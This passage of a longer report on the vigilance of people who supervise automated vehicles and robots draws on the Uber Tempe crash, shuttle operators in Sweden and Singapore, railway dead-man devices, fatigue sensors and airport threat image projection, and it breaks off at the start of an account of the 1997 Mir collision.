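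Complacency builds up over weeks of watching a machine get things right, so an operator can already be complacent when her shift starts. This operator had completed 73 uneventful or nearly uneventful laps, and on the night of the crash she looked away repeatedly before anything went wrong. She had no disciplinary record at Uber and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had already caught 18 other operators, so she was not an exception. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails.

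However, that diagnosis rests on general research. Nobody measured how much she trusted the car, and people also use phones when driving ordinary cars. The two explanations are still compatible. She missed the pedestrian because she chose to break the rule, but given the conditions of the job, Uber should have expected such a lapse from some operator. The conditions matter more to a company planning such a job, because if it dismisses an operator who breaks the rule, the replacement will work under the same conditions.

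One crash cannot show how common such lapses are. Investigators examined this drive closely because the operator's lapse coincided with a pedestrian in the road, but most lapses have no consequences. Uber's checks don't reveal the rate either, because the company kept a record only when a check found a violation. Nobody knows whether the 18 offenders turned up among a few dozen videos or among thousands. Uber's accident log lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the automation driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The log can't show how common lapses are because it leaves out the times an operator looked away without a collision and the times an alert operator prevented one.

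### What changed in test fleets

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, and put a second operator back in the car. The operator in the passenger seat now had to watch the road as well as record events. If the operator behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also began recertifying operators every year, and its new training covered distraction, fatigue and communication between the two operators.

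Uber also reduced the need for a fast human response. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active while its own system was driving, removed the one-second delay and let its software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. These changes probably did more to protect pedestrians than any change to the operator's job, because they would work even if both people in the car were looking elsewhere.

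Uber had previously let operators drive for up to ten hours a day, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half. It now limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Shorter spells should help reduce the vigilance decrement, but this limit would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because that operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

Other developers have built programmes to manage fatigue among safety operators. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components: continuing education, guidelines for reporting fatigue, real-time checks of alertness, extra tasks to keep operators engaged, and schedules that adapt to the operator's condition. It adds that no quick technical fix makes operators more vigilant, and that the full set of measures works only if operators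 and employers trust each other. Regulators had set few requirements at the time of the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies apply for permission to test and explain how they would manage operators' inattentiveness. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators.

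### Alert operators who did not look

Ahlström and colleagues studied better-rested and better-treated operators, which helps separate the effects of fatigue from those of complacency. They followed the eight people who supervised three automated shuttles in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles ran at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb. In one part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift and rated their sleepiness every five minutes. In the other, they recorded their sleep, sleepiness and stress for two months.

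The operators were seldom sleepy, although they slept less than six hours on more than a quarter of the nights before a shift. Only about 1 per cent of the ratings they gave before and after shifts reached the level that the researchers counted as sleepy. Their sleepiness rose by roughly one point on a nine-point scale during each hour of driving, but they rated themselves about as alert in the last hour of the shift as in the first. Their blinks were slightly longer in the last hour.

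The researchers also picked six places on the route, such as crossings and bus stops, and decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at each. The operators failed to look left in 21 per cent of the cases where they should have, right in 38 per cent and behind in 58 per cent. They spent 3 per cent of their time looking at their phones, which they also used for some work tasks.

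These omissions did not build up over the shift. Averaged across places, the published figures show that operators missed 58 per cent of looks behind in the first hour and 57 per cent in the last. Missed looks to the left went from 21 to 22 per cent, and missed looks to the right fell from 40 to 36 per cent. If vigilance had declined over the shift, these figures should have risen. The pattern fits a settled habit better, and the operators had been supervising these shuttles for more than a year.

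The habit may not have been complacency. The glasses recorded where operators looked, but not what they noticed in their peripheral vision. The study also didn't compare the operators' behavior with how they drove an ordinary bus on the same route, so it can't show that automation caused the omissions. Some of the missed looks may have been unnecessary, since no accident occurred while the researchers were recording. But people at the site reported that at other times shuttles ran red lights and drove over obstacles, so the operators did not always step in when they should have.

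Ahlström and colleagues describe their results as a best case. The employer had handpicked the operators from its bus drivers for their health and dedication, and let them take short breaks when needed. The operators also spent 40 per cent of their working days driving a city bus or tram, which would have given them regular practice at manual driving. A larger service might not be able to match all of these conditions.

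### Singapore's shuttle services

Safety operators often describe the work as intense. Sarah Ahmad supervises shuttles for the ride-hailing company Grab in Singapore's Punggol district. In CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions*, she said the job required more alertness than driving, though passengers had told her she could do it asleep. She compared herself to an instructor with a student at the wheel. Her trainers taught her to put her hands on her lap, whereas Uber told its operators to hold theirs over the wheel. She once took over because the shuttle did not recognise a traffic marshal's signals to drive past some roadworks.

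Sherman Seng, who works for the rival company ComfortDelGro, told the same outlet that he had to concentrate almost all the time. *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*, in The Straits Times, reports that he works from about 8 am to 6.30 pm and gets up to stretch every two hours. Both safety operators were talking to reporters about their current employers' services, and nobody measured where they looked. Their accounts are good evidence that supervising feels demanding. It also felt demanding to the participants in Greenlee's driving simulator, who still became worse at detecting hazards.

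Singapore's one reported collision caused by a safety operator in 2026 followed an unnecessary intervention. On 17 January a ComfortDelGro shuttle responded correctly to an object on the road, but its operator took control anyway and the vehicle hit a road divider. No passengers were on board. The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro rolls out invitational rides on its autonomous shuttle service in Punggol* (2026) reports that the company suspended the service's development for about two weeks, sent all its operators on a week-long refresher course and began to monitor their behaviour more closely. The company also reviewed its rules for switching between automatic and manual driving with the transport regulator. It is unclear from the published findings whether the operator misjudged the situation or handled the vehicle badly. Either way, pressing operators to intervene at the slightest doubt would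 risk more collisions of this kind.

In a near miss on 5 November, a Grab vehicle turned left as a girl began to cross the road. The vehicle detected her, braked and steered away, and the safety operator did the same. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026) takes this account from the regulator's first quarterly report, which recorded no injuries in 189,300 kilometres between January and September. Readers can't judge from that record how attentive the operators were, because it doesn't include how often the vehicles needed them to intervene. That need appears to be falling. In The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro serves over 1,500 riders in Punggol AV trial*, a ComfortDelGro manager said that manual interventions were declining as the system adapted to local roads. The company's operators will therefore have less to do on each watch, as Uber's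 operators did.

### Keeping the watch from a distance

Some safety operators will probably move from the vehicle to a control room. Ahmad has already qualified to manage several vehicles remotely, and Seng told CNA that he saw remote operation as one way to stay employed once shuttles no longer need anyone on board.

A control room would make some of Uber's failings easier to correct. Supervisors could watch for phone use directly instead of searching through video, and colleagues at nearby desks could do some of what the second person in the car used to do. Ahlström and colleagues point out that rest and scheduling would matter as much for remote operators as for those on board. But a remote operator does not feel the vehicle brake or swerve, a cue that might draw an inattentive person's eyes back to the road.

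A remote operator also has less time to react, because video takes time to reach him and his commands take time to reach the vehicle. If those delays added up to half a second, they would use about a fifth of the 2.5 seconds that an attentive operator had in Tempe once the car reached the straight. At 45 mph, the car would travel 33 feet in that half-second.

An operator supervising several vehicles would watch each one even less. Someone who divides his attention equally among three cars is looking away from each of them two-thirds of the time, even if he never glances at a phone, whereas the Tempe operator looked down one-third of the time. Nobody could rely on even a conscientious operator in that position to prevent a collision that develops in four seconds, so the vehicle would have to do its own emergency braking.

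A company could instead put its remote operators on call and have the vehicle alert them when it needs help. That would have worked for the disengagement 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, which the operator handled three seconds after the alert, but it would not have saved the pedestrian, because the car's only alert about her came 0.2 seconds before impact.

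## Train drivers' vigilance devices and the monitoring of remote operators' alertness

Railways had to monitor train drivers' alertness long before anyone supervised a car from a control room. A train driver may have nothing to adjust for many minutes, and one who falls asleep cannot stop the train. Most trains therefore have a "dead man's" handle or pedal, which the driver must hold in place. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* explains that the brakes come on if the driver lets go or ignores warning lights and sounds.

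Other devices require the driver to act repeatedly. Drivers in China traditionally had to press a pedal at least once every 30 seconds, according to *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains*. If a driver missed a press, an alarm sounded, and seven seconds later the train braked to a stop. At 300 km/h, a train would cover about three kilometres in the 37 seconds between the last press and the start of braking. Some devices also restart the timer whenever the driver uses the throttle, brake or horn, so a busy driver never hears the alarm. Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* warns that a driver can defeat these devices by nudging the throttle without paying attention to the line.

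Drivers can also press a pedal properly without paying attention. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, cite experiments and operational studies going back decades in which drivers learned to respond almost automatically and kept operating the device correctly after their vigilance and awareness of the situation had declined. Fisk and Schneider found that people can detect a consistent signal almost without effort after enough practice. Likewise, a pedal that always requires the same response is easy to keep pressing, so it is a poor test of attention.

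Bosch and colleagues' own study illustrates the problem but does not prove it. Fourteen professional drivers drove a simulated train for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task, and drove for another 15 minutes. Their average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale. Their average score for missed dead-man's-handle reminders barely changed, from 0.47 in the first drive to 0.43 in the second, but the median rose from 0.22 to 0.47 and the drivers varied widely. They may also not have been tired enough for their performance to suffer.

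To be ready to intervene, an operator has to be awake, attend to the right thing, understand what is happening, and be able to respond correctly. A pedal tests only whether the operator is awake. An awake operator may be looking at a phone, may watch a robot's camera picture without realising that the robot is about to tip off a kerb, or may realise it and not know which command will stop it. The safety operator in Tempe would probably have passed a pedal test, since she answered an alert within three seconds while a television show was streaming on her phone.

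### Measuring sleepiness and fatigue

Sleepiness comes from lost sleep and from working at the wrong time of day, whereas mental fatigue builds up during a task. A rest break may relieve mental fatigue but cannot replace a night's sleep. Most measures respond to both, so they do not show which one an operator has.

One common measure is PERCLOS, the share of time that a person's eyes are mostly shut, which a camera can record without contact. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) describes its use on 20 people in a simulated self-driving car. The researchers used monotony and afternoon sessions, not sleep deprivation, to tire them, and expected signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes, based on earlier studies. Eyelid measures work best on people who are very sleepy. Bosch and colleagues cite a test in a real vehicle on a driving track, in which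 long eyelid closures and other blink measures reliably detected impaired driving after severe sleep deprivation. Their own simulator study measured the length of blinks rather than PERCLOS, and the nine drivers with usable recordings blinked for just as long after the memory task as before it. Demanding visual work may keep people's eyes open even when they are tired. Eyelid measures can also miss an operator who is daydreaming with open eyes.

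Heart and breathing sensors measure how aroused the body is. As people become less aroused, their breathing tends to slow and their heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to rise. Bosch and colleagues found both changes after the memory task, in the simulator and among six other drivers who followed the same procedure on a real track in Saxony. Average heart rate variability rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation in both places. The researchers recommend these two measures as the most promising, but none of their statistical tests was significant. On the track, they had usable heart recordings from only five drivers. Even if heart rate variability had changed in the same direction in all five, that would happen by chance one time in 16, and researchers usually require less than one in 20.

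The study also had no comparison group that rested for the hour, so sitting still could have caused some of the change. Bosch and colleagues did not calculate how often each sensor would correctly flag a tired driver or wrongly flag an alert one, which an employer would need to know before relying on it. They point out that hard mental work causes a different kind of fatigue from long, uneventful monitoring. A remote operator's relaxed heartbeat could result from ten minutes without any events rather than from fatigue.

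Brain activity seems to reflect attention more directly, and earlier simulator studies identified tired drivers and pilots very accurately using electrodes on the scalp. Those studies were often small and done in controlled conditions. Bosch and colleagues expected slow "theta" waves at the front of the head to strengthen with fatigue, but the waves stayed level in the simulator and weakened on the track. The equipment is also awkward, since drivers in the simulator wore 26 electrodes attached with gel.

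A control room would avoid some of the technical problems. Vibration on the real train broke sensor connections, and running several sensors at once overloaded the wireless link, so only three of the six drivers produced usable blink data. Sun glare and tunnels can also interfere with cameras in a train cab. Cameras should work better for a remote operator, who sits at a fixed desk in steady light, but that would not make eyelid closure a better measure of attention.

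A short reaction-time test can screen operators before a shift or during a break. Signals appear at unpredictable intervals, the operator presses a button as soon as each one appears, and the computer records slow responses and misses. In one simulator experiment, 28 people drove for an hour through a monotonous landscape, and their reactions on this kind of test were significantly slower afterwards. The test shows how quickly someone can react when told to concentrate for a few minutes, but not whether they will concentrate three hours later. Practice also complicates the results. Bosch and colleagues had drivers sound the horn when they saw orange objects beside the track, and the simulator drivers' average response time fell from 4.5 to 3.7 seconds after the tiring task, probably because they had got used to looking for the objects.

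Asking people how sleepy they feel is easy, but Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* that mental fatigue can build up without the operator noticing. People also forget to answer. During a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base, even participants who were researchers had trouble regularly completing short reports on their own condition. Even an accurate answer is a poor measure of attention. The Swedish shuttle operators rated themselves alert but failed to look behind on more than half of the occasions when the researchers thought it necessary.

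### Attune and the direction of gaze

Eye trackers record where a person is looking, which makes them the most direct of these measures for someone whose job is to watch a screen. Zhou and colleagues built Attune to study what draws a robot operator's gaze and why. The operator watches two robots at work, each filmed by a ceiling camera, a head camera and a gripper camera, while the tracker records which of the six views they are looking at. Attune then replays some of the moments when the operator's gaze moved from one view to another. The operator explains why they left the first view and why they went to the second, and says whether the move was deliberate or a reaction to something that caught their eye. A language model groups the explanations into patterns, which the operator can correct. The aim is to let designers adapt robots' behaviour so that a robot doing a risky job holds the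 operator's attention and the others do not distract from it.

Twelve people with no experience of the system each watched eight minutes of recorded video of robots in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each robot activity. If a robot spent 10 per cent of the session gripping things, but gripping attracted 20 per cent of viewers' shifts of gaze from the other robot, gripping would score 2. Precise handling and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, people who watched the same setting agreed fairly well about which actions drew their eyes (0.54 to 0.70), but agreement across all 12 was only 0.24.

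The low score for idle robots is worrying, because a robot that has stopped moving may be the one that needs help. One participant reported becoming bored when a robot got stuck, and regaining interest only when it seemed to have discovered a new object. Operators who watch several robots may therefore need an alert when one stops, since they are unlikely to notice it otherwise.

The experiment did not measure how well participants detected problems, because they had no failures to find and no controls to use. It was also too short to show much of a vigilance decrement. To keep participants focused, the researchers told them to talk aloud to the robots. Zhou and colleagues accept that the results may not apply to trained operators, larger fleets or live video.

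### Understanding the scene and acting on it

Even perfect gaze records would show only that an operator looked. Attune goes a little further by collecting people's reasons for looking, but they give these after the event, when they already know what the robot did next. One participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had produced a "fake" memory. A reason for looking also doesn't show whether the person understood what they saw.

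The table sets out how far a good result on each measure counts as evidence of the four things an operator needs.

| Measure | Awake | Attending | Understanding | Able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal or button | Usually | No | No | No |
| Eyelid closure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Heart rate, breathing and brain activity | Partly | Weakly | No | No |
| Reaction-time test | During the test | To the test only | No | No |
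| Self-report | Partly | Weakly | No | No |
| Gaze direction | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Answers to real help requests | Yes | Yes | For similar requests | For similar requests |

Only the operator's actual work gives much evidence that they understand a situation or can act on it. When a vehicle sends a request to confirm that the road ahead is clear, a supervisor can check the operator's answer against the recording. Each request also checks that an on-call operator is awake, as the railway pedal does for a train driver, but unlike the pedal it usually requires them to look at the scene. Requests about things like shadows on the road supply plenty of this evidence, but there is little for hard interventions. Employers can partly fill this gap by planting test events, as airports do in baggage screening.

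### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked companies that run automated vehicles how they manage tiredness and distraction among remote operators. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, reported the longest shifts, 12 hours by day or night. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo also described their shifts and breaks. The details below are the companies' own statements.

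| Company | Shift | Breaks | Measures against distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and further breaks, away from the workstation | Limits on personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | Phones out of reach; no web browsing or video streaming |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Software that detects inattention |
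| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a night shift | Operators can log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor |

Aurora's operators alternate between four shifts one week and three the next, an average of 42 hours a week. That total is ordinary, but a long watch and lost sleep are most likely to coincide in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift. If Tesla's operators spread their three breaks evenly, they work for almost two hours at a time, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility. All of these schedules require much longer watches than Mackworth's half-hour ones. That matters less than it would for safety operators, because most of these operators answer requests rather than search for problems. But answering requests can be tiring too, as it was for the students who became less accurate at judging images from simulated drones as their session went on.

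The other replies were less detailed. Zoox said that its operators take regular breaks and that supervisors monitor their performance in real time, but did not say how long a shift lasts. Nuro described its fatigue programme only in general terms, and Motional did not mention fatigue. No company reported how many operators it had sent home tired, or how many requests had gone unanswered because an operator was not paying attention. Tesla did not explain what its software measures, so readers can't tell whether it tracks operators' eyes or only times their responses.

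Waymo already had a fatigue programme for the trained operators of its vehicles when it published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Its letter to Markey describes its measures for remote operators. To prevent fatigue, Waymo keeps interactions short and lets operators take breaks easily. To detect it, the company has a wellness programme that assesses "cognitive overload", but also relies on operators to recognise that they are tired. A tired operator logs out, the software stops sending that person requests, and other operators take over the work.

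Detection is the weakest part, because fatigue can build up unnoticed. At May Mobility, managers do more of the detecting. Before each shift, operators answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. Managers keep looking for signs of fatigue during the day and can take an operator off duty immediately. A manager's impression is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on the tired operator's own judgement.

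Waymo's response works only if enough other people are on duty. The company has about 70 remote operators working at any time, so it can do without one for half an hour. A small company with a single operator on the night shift has nobody to take over, like a railway with one driver per train. *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains* points out that once the pedal device has stopped a train with a drowsy driver, nobody alert is on board to restart it.

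### False alarms and privacy

A monitoring system will sometimes flag an alert operator as drowsy. On a train, such a false alarm is serious because an unnecessary stop delays the train and disrupts the timetable. It does less harm with an on-call operator, whose next request can go to a colleague, but there may be a great many false alarms. If a camera checked each of 70 alert operators once a minute and wrongly flagged them as drowsy in 1 per cent of checks, it would produce 42 false alarms an hour, and supervisors would soon ignore them.

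A company could reduce false alarms by acting only after three bad readings in a row. If the errors were independent, monitoring the 70 operators would then produce about one false alarm every ten days. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because glasses that cause one false reading will probably cause another a minute later. A three-minute wait is acceptable for finding out who needs a break, but it is far too long for an operator on watch who may have four seconds to prevent a collision.

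Even an accurate monitor may encourage people to take risks. *A Fuzzy Model to Interpret Data of Drive Performances from Patients* suggests that drivers who feel themselves falling asleep may carry on, trusting the device to intervene. *A Preliminary Review of Fatigue Among Rail Staff* criticizes the railway's automatic brake for acting only when the driver is already fatigued, and recommends detecting and managing fatigue earlier. For remote operators, this means making it easy for them to stop work before any alarm sounds.

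Operators may also fear that an employer will use the data to judge them and dismiss the weaker ones. Grzeszczuk and colleagues say companies can make monitoring more acceptable by being open about it and introducing it gradually. They add that operators can benefit too, because records of where they look can reveal a badly arranged workstation. Openness alone would not stop a company from later using the records against its staff. Zhou and colleagues suggest firmer limits for Attune, since repeated sessions could build a detailed profile of each person. They want companies to state how long they will keep the data, who can see it and how they will use it. They also recommend deleting the data after the session and restricting who receives the raw gaze video.

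Protecting operators' privacy partly serves safety too, because operators who expect punishment will hide their tiredness. May Mobility says that it takes tired operators off duty without disciplining them, and Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue. Tesla also lets operators stop work if they report fatigue, but it warns in its letter that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who is tired at the end of a long shift might reasonably be unsure which of those rules would apply to him, and so not report it.

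## Airport baggage screening: rare targets and planted test images

Even a rested, attentive operator can miss something in plain view if it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. Airport security screeners face this problem because almost none of the bags they X-ray contain a gun or a bomb.

On-call operators are also vulnerable to missing rare targets. Help requests may reach them every few minutes, but few of those requests may need anything other than the usual answer. If 99 of every 100 dark patches that stop a vehicle are shadows and one is a hole, an operator who has cleared shadows all week may clear the hole too.

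### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, which looked somewhat like an X-ray of a packed bag. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent and decided much more quickly that a picture contained no tool.

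People who seldom find a target need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner when they have found nothing, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. They also look directly at fewer objects in each picture, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. These habits are usually harmless. If one picture in 100 contains a tool, someone who always answered "no tool" without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time.

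The vigilance decrement develops during a watch, whereas the low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear. A screener who has not seen a real bomb in years does not expect to find one, so he may miss one in the first bag of the day. He also has more time to find it than Mackworth's subjects had for noticing a skipped step. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on.

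In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional screeners examined simulated X-ray images for an hour. Their performance did not decline, with or without breaks, but changing the share of bags that contained a threat changed how readily they reported one. Breaks made the screeners less distressed but would not make them expect threats more often.

Professional training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave newly trained American screeners five sets of bag images. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Some of that later improvement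 may have come from practice, since the screeners had already completed four sets.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found a similar difference among experienced breast-screening specialists doing their real jobs. The researchers added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. They may also have reported cancers more readily in that session because a false alarm would not have worried a real patient.

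Surveillance video is closer to what an on-watch operator sees. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, people monitored simulated footage from several cameras for two hours. They missed about 45 per cent of threats when the session contained two, and 25 per cent when it contained 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Because the pictures were moving and the watch lasted two hours, some of these misses may have come from the vigilance decrement.

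### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many people who miss a rare target have seen it, but are so used to pressing the "no" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among 3 to 18 everyday objects. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next picture.

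| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed before corrections | Tools missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could press a key to correct their responses, they missed no more tools at 2 per cent prevalence than at 10 per cent. They used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they evidently knew they had missed a tool.

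Haste seems to explain most of the extra misses of rare targets in easy searches, but not in cluttered images like those at an airport, where targets are hard to recognise. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the objects did not overlap, and people answered in under three seconds on average. Van Wert and colleagues later let people correct their answers while searching simulated baggage X-rays, and they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Miss rates also stayed relatively high in an earlier experiment that penalised people for answering too fast, though Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before starting to search or been distracted by watching their own speed.

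An undo button would be an easy safeguard to add for remote operators in either case. It would work only if the robot paused before acting on an answer, because an operator who realises a second too late that a dark patch was a hole cannot undo the robot's fall.

### How threat image projection works

The usual countermeasure at airports is to make threats less rare by faking them. The idea is older than baggage screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now do this with threat image projection, or TIP, which works as follows for cabin baggage:

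1. The software selects between 1 and 4 per cent of bags and adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon, at a random position, to the image of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener examines the image as usual and presses a button if he suspects a threat.
3. If he detects the fake, a message tells him so at once. If he doesn't respond within a set time, a message tells him that he missed it. If he raises the alarm over a bag with no fake in it, the message tells him that too, and staff inspect the bag.
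4. The software logs a hit or a miss under his name.
5. After detecting a fake, he examines the bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real weapon.

Screeners know that the system tests them with planted images, but they don't know which bags have one. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose test scores fall below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared screeners' scores on planted images (TIP scores) with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their baggage. The scores came from about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, and those who did better on planted images also did better on real ones. By a rough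 calculation from the published odds, a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average would find about 85 per cent of the real items. Screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a TIP score overstates how many real items someone would catch.

A few planted images are not enough to judge an individual screener. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year the number had risen to 189, because most screeners were scoring near the top and their scores differed little.

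### Whether planted images improve detection

Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but that does not show that TIP made screeners better at finding weapons. They may have improved through training and experience, or come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10 per cent of them a year. The data also included no screeners who worked without TIP.

The best evidence that planted targets help comes from experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts of frequent targets and told them whether each answer was right, but this also increased false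 alarms. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, from a British centre for security research, concludes that short bursts of TIP images work just as well when spaced further apart. An airport could therefore run a burst at a quiet time instead of spreading the images through the day.

Planted targets are not always the best option. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which takes more labour but doesn't require convincing fakes.

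### A planted request for a remote operator

A remote operator works much like a screener of hold baggage, who is away from the bags and sees only their images. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how airports can show these screeners complete stored images of bags that are not there, some with a bomb and some without. A robot company could likewise store the camera footage, map and message from an old help request whose correct answer it now knows, and send them through the normal queue as if a robot had just stopped.

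The operator would assess the scene and answer. The software would block the answer from reaching any robot, show the operator that the request was a test and whether he got it right, and log the result. If the company also planted harmless scenes, it could count false alarms and so measure an operator's sensitivity separately from his criterion.

Planted test recordings work for remote assistance but not for remote driving, which needs a simulator because recorded video does not change when the operator turns the wheel. Testing an operator who is monitoring a live feed is riskier, because the recording would have to cover the live picture and could hide a real hazard as it develops.

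Suppose a desk receives a request every two and a half minutes, as in the earlier example with ten operators, and 1 per cent of those requests are tests set by the company. An operator would get about two tests in an eight-hour shift, or 100 in about 50 shifts. He would also face four real hard interventions a year. If he worked 220 shifts a year and all the tests were hard cases, more than 99 per cent of the hard cases he faced would be tests.

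It is unclear whether any robot or vehicle company already plants test requests. The measures that companies described to Senator Markey did not include any.

### What could go wrong

Operators may learn to recognise the tests because some TIP images look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at a different angle from everything else in a tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 TIP images, each with and without the threat. Misaligned threats were easier to detect, but only about one image in six had one. The researchers estimated that without misaligned threats, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of the fakes instead of 11.7 per cent. Fakes in nearly empty bags distorted the scores more, and detection was about 10 percentage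 points lower when the researchers excluded simple images.

A robot company would probably find it harder than an airport to keep operators from recognizing tests. An old recording might show rain on a dry day, or a shop that has since closed. The company would also run out of good recordings. The airport had about 1,000 weapon images for each type of X-ray machine, whereas the hypothetical fleet has only 40 hard failures a year. An operator who got two tests a shift would see all 40 in 20 shifts, and there would be fewer new failures to record as the robots became more reliable.

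An operator who knows that nearly every hard case is a test may also take a real one less seriously. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may make a related mistake by assuming that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. They recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners keep expecting real threats. A robot company could run similar tests by having staff put a real obstacle in a robot's path on a closed site.

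A test can delay a real request. If a test takes one minute and real requests reach the desk at random, every two and a half minutes on average, the chance that one arrives during the test is about one in three. The software could withdraw the test when a real request arrives, or send tests only when a colleague is free. Either approach would test operators mainly when they were not busy, so a good score would be weak evidence of how they cope under pressure.

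Frequent tests may also make operators too ready to intervene, since the bursts that improved detection in the laboratory also increased false alarms. An unnecessary stop usually delays the robot by only a few seconds, but the shuttle collision in Singapore in January 2026 followed an unnecessary takeover. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the automation. Planted requests should damage trust less if the operator learns immediately that no robot failed.

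The most serious limitation is that a company can plant only failures that it has recorded or imagined. In a recent laboratory experiment, people searched for two rare letters, and planted trials helped them find each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in those trials. In a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, detection also depended on how often each item appeared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Practice on a hundred planted potholes may therefore not help an operator notice that a robot is about to drive onto wet concrete.

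## The Mir collision of 1997: teleoperation skill after months without practice

A planted request can exercise an operator's judgement, but it gives no practice in moving a machine. On 25 June 1997, a cosmonaut steering an uncrewed cargo craft by remote control crashed it into the Russian space station Mir. He had last trained on a simulator four months earlier. Skill decay may therefore have contributed to the accident, although he also lacked the instruments that would normally have shown how fast the craft was approaching.

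The craft was Progress M-34, a seven-tonne supply ship that the crew had unloaded. Progress ships normally docked automatically using Kurs, a Ukrainian radar system. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford Kurs as Ukraine's prices rose, so it turned to TORU, a manual system it already had.

### Steering by television

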